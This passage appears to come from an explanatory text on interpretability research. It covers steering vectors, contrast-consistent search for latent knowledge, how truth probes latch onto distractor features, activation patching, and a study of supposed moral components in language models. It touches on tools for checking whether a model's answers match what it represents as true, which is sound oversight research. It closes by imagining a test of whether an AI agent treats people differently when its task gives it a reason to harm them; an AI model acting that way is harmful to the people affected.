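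Tan and colleagues balanced their pairs so that the desired answer was equally often "A" or "B" and, where applicable, "Yes" or "No". Steering was still often more effective for one label than for the other. Balancing solved the problem in the two-number example because the effects there add up. In real models, the effect of a vector apparently depends on the label of the desired answer, which is an interaction.

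Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two sides barely overlapped along the averaged direction. Checking for these properties can give useful warning that steering may work poorly, but it can't rule out a confound. If the honest answer were always "Yes", every difference in the example would be (2, 4), so the pairs would agree perfectly even though honesty was completely confounded with saying "Yes".

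The model may have the concept even when the averaged direction separates the two sides poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes data in which the two sides overlap considerably along that direction, but a classifier using a different direction separates them fairly well.

### Contrast-consistent search

To build an honesty vector, someone has to know which answers are honest. That is a problem if we want to learn what a model represents as true on questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, *contrast-consistent search*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works like this:

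1. Write each yes-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the hidden state for each. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state, so that the words themselves no longer separate the two groups.
3. Define a probe that turns a hidden state φ into a probability, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the logit choice model.
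4. Choose θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

Here p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p⁻ is the same for the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second term keeps the probe from assigning 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

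Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets. Across five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not.

The loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". If p⁺ and p⁻ sum to one, swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever labeling was more accurate, which requires knowing some correct answers, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle. In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, reversing the sign of every reward similarly left the predicted behavior unchanged.

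### Probes that find something other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss leaves much more than the sign undetermined. Because the loss does not refer to truth, a probe can minimize it by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. A probe that outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd, has zero loss because its probabilities always sum to one and are never in doubt.

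A simple probe may be unable to compute such a property from the hidden states, and even if one could, training might not find it. So the proof doesn't show that the method fails in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probe's accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance, and in many training runs the probe detected the added word perfectly.

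In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and stated her opinion of each film. The researchers had chosen these opinions at random. The probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Other methods that don't use labels failed in the same way. The researchers concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

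A later paper, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), addresses the problem of prominent features by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately. If prompts with "Banana" and "Shed" form separate clusters, normalizing should remove much of the difference between them.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) makes it easier to detect that a set of pairs has a confound. If two statements differ only in truth, their centered hidden states should be opposite along the truth direction and cancel along it when added. Schouten and Bloem look for the directions along which variation shrinks most when they add the two sides of each pair. The pairs probably isolate one feature if a single direction stands out, and probably differ in several ways if several do.

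Contrast-consistent search does little better than guessing on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. Several directions stood out for this dataset. The strongest tracked whether an answer described something pleasant. In one question, for example, the guests either "went hungry" or "were gracious" after a host served dinner. The second-strongest direction picked the sensible answer 70% of the time. The model apparently represented the right answer, but the difference in pleasantness within the pairs was more prominent.

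Newer tests suggest that the original objection still applies. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B judge solutions to math problems, with a character in the prompt agreeing with a randomly chosen solution. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, the results of nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

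Centering can also remove information about truth along with information about wording. If "Yes" were correct for every training question, the average "Yes" state would include whatever true answers have in common, and centering would subtract it. Consistent with this, Canavan and colleagues found that probes worked worse when every solution in the training data was correct. Surprisingly, the probes worked about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong.

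Combining many probes or adding some easy questions with known answers helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues also warn that failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

Probes trained with labels can pick up the wrong feature too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements classified them almost perfectly in early layers, but misclassified almost all negated statements. Perhaps these probes detected whether the things mentioned belong together. Such a probe would label "Paris is in France" as true, but would also label "Paris is not in France" as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe also worked on negated statements.

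Schouten and Bloem separated these features by varying both the country and the word "not" in statements about cities. They found one direction for whether the statement was true, another for whether the city was in the named country, and a third for negation. A factorial design can therefore help separate features in activations, as it does in moral judgments.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites further evidence that truth probes transfer poorly to new data and are sensitive to paraphrases and typos, although training on several datasets together helps. When a probe fails, the model may still contain the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites research in which a change of context rotated and rescaled the truth direction without destroying it, so a probe trained in another context measured the wrong direction.

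### Copying activity from one side to the other

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Activation patching* tests whether a particular activation affects the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The model continues with "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". It continues with "Rome".
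3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run.

Suppose we score each run by the probability of "Paris" minus the probability of "Rome", and get 0.9 for the Eiffel Tower and −0.9 for the Colosseum. If the third run scores 0, the copied activation has moved the score halfway. Researchers repeat this for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts to find where the difference between the two landmarks affects the answer. Each patch is a minimal contrast, because the second and third runs differ only in the replaced activation.

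A failed patch is harder to interpret. If two heads each carry the name of the city, replacing one may leave the answer at "Rome", so someone who tests them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. A copied activation may also be incompatible with its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that researchers who use patching also remove the component, patch in unrelated activations, and test on new prompts.

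### The search for moral components

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) used all these kinds of intervention to examine how models make moral judgments. A component that affects whether a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong" may respond to moral content. But it could also respond to any judgment of conduct, including judgments of manners or prudence, or just to the word "morally".

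They tested these explanations in 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, and the other seven were versions of those models trained to follow instructions.

To find candidate components, they started with 73 moral pairs, such as "Lying to save innocent lives is morally" and "Lying to save your public face is morally". The controls were 32 descriptive pairs, such as "The weather in Paris during summer is typically" and the same phrase with "winter" in place of "summer". They ran the worse version of each pair many times, each time copying in the output of one attention head from the better version. For moral pairs, the score was the total probability of words like "acceptable" and "right" minus that of words like "wrong" and "bad".

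In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the controls. So many heads are unlikely to specialize in morality. The controls differed from the moral pairs in subject, final words and the words that counted as answers. In a pilot, the researchers compared the moral pairs with 81 judgments by nonmoral standards that had the same ending and answer words. The average head's effect was 1.03 times as large on the moral pairs as on these new controls, compared with 2.25 times with the original controls.

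To correct for such overall differences, they divided each head's effect by the sum of all the heads' effects on the same pair. If three heads have effects of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 on a moral pair and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 on a control pair, every effect is twice as large on the moral pair. But the heads' shares are 50%, 25% and 25% on both pairs, so none of them is selective for moral content.

In each model, Liga and colleagues kept the ten heads whose effects had differed most between the original moral pairs and the controls. They then tested these heads on new pairs with better controls:

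| Kind of pair | Example (better / worse) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic | 24 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

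Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept a pair if at least four of the five agreed with both the intended better version and the intended kind of standard, and if it met limits on how moral it seemed. This left 227 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about the other four standards. Every pair appeared once with the ending "is morally" and once with "is", which separated the effect of the word "morally" from that of the content.

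### What the better controls showed

The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs judged by the other four standards. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't (0.84 to 0.96). Without the word, the heads' share was still four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads, so they weren't merely detecting the word.

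The models' preferences also partly depended on these heads. When the prompt contained "morally", replacing the heads' outputs with their averages reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other judgments. Without the word, the reductions were 18% and 21%. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

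Liga and colleagues tested whether poor controls could have led the original search to pick the wrong heads. They chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio was 1.04 with "morally" and 0.99 without it. Heads chosen in the same way for the other judgments were about as selective for those judgments, or slightly more so (1.01 and 1.12).

The original ten heads accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on judgments of conduct than on descriptions of things. Even this difference was not clearly a response to norms. In 58 additional pairs, something good or bad happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, but no one's conduct was at issue. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads' share of the effect was the same on these pairs as on the non-moral judgments of conduct. When it was included, their share was about halfway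 between those for the non-moral judgments and the descriptions of things.

The word "morally" had more influence on another kind of component. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that approximates a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few *features* from a large learned set. Liga and colleagues took 91 features of a Llama-3.2-1B layer that had separated the original moral prompts from neutral ones, and swapped the last words of the prompts. The average activation of the features was:

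| Content | Ends in "typically" or another neutral phrase | Ends in "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.007 | 0.150 |
| Neutral | 0.001 | 0.096 |

The full table shows that these features mostly detect the word. Someone who compared only the top right cell with the bottom left one would mistake them for moral features. The new pairs confirmed that all 14 sets of features in the study mostly detect the word, but the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they might have missed features that respond to moral content.

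The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction from acceptable and unacceptable versions of the non-moral judgments. Adding it to the hidden states made all 14 models judge moral, non-moral and descriptive cases more favorably.

### What is specific to moral judgments

The models could nevertheless tell the standards apart. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard people had assigned 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five. This information had only a small effect on their verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed the direction associated with moral words from the hidden state of the eight smallest models, the preference for the better version fell in seven of them by 2% to 11% on moral pairs, and by less or not at all on the others.

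A few hundred neurons in four Llama models also seemed specific to morality. Removing them lowered the moral preference by 5% to 9% and barely affected other judgments. But the researchers then tested pairs that differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Removing the neurons weakened the judgments of both cases about equally, so the neurons probably respond more to the kind of situation than to the moral standard.

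These results are good evidence against calling a component moral just because it responds differently to moral and neutral prompts. They are weaker evidence that no specialized moral machinery exists, because the prompts were short English phrases and the models were much smaller than the leading ones. When the models instead had to choose between options labeled "A" and "B", only six or seven of the 14, depending on the kind of pair, were damaged more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets.

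### Differences from contrasts in human behavior

A researcher can run a model on both versions of a pair from the same starting state, so neither memory of the first version nor fatigue affects the second run. The researcher can also read the model's next-word probabilities directly, without repeating the question. The kidney respondent, however, can't forget the original comparison before judging the edited one, and using a different respondent for each version introduces differences between people.

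Researchers can also change a model's internal activity between the question and the answer. Suppose a model, like the kidney respondent, chooses Patient A when A has waited seven years but not three. It may treat the long wait as a reason of fairness to choose A, or as a sign that A is very ill. If researchers could locate the model's estimate of how ill A is, they could copy that estimate from the three-year version into the seven-year version and see whether the choice changes. With a person, we can only state how ill the patients are and hope the person believes it.

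Armstrong's account of bias requires this kind of access, because it holds that whether something is a taste or a bias depends on which facts one part of the mind passes to another. In an AI model, researchers could try to check whether the number on the wheel takes the same route as the fact about nuts. They would still need to assume, as Armstrong does, that the route determines whether something is a value.

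Finding a representation of something in a model doesn't show that the model values it. The model in the film-review experiment represented Alice's opinions prominently enough for a probe to find them, but this doesn't suggest that it shared them. Likewise, an anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without personally condemning those acts.

Showing that a representation affects the answer is stronger evidence, but the answer may still be only a prediction of what people would write. A base model learns to continue sentences as their writers would, so the heads that make "wrong" more likely after a description of cruelty could be part of that prediction. Liga and colleagues measured next-word probabilities, not free-form answers or behavior. A more direct test would be to remove the same heads from an AI agent and see whether it treats people differently when its task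 gives it a reason to harm them.
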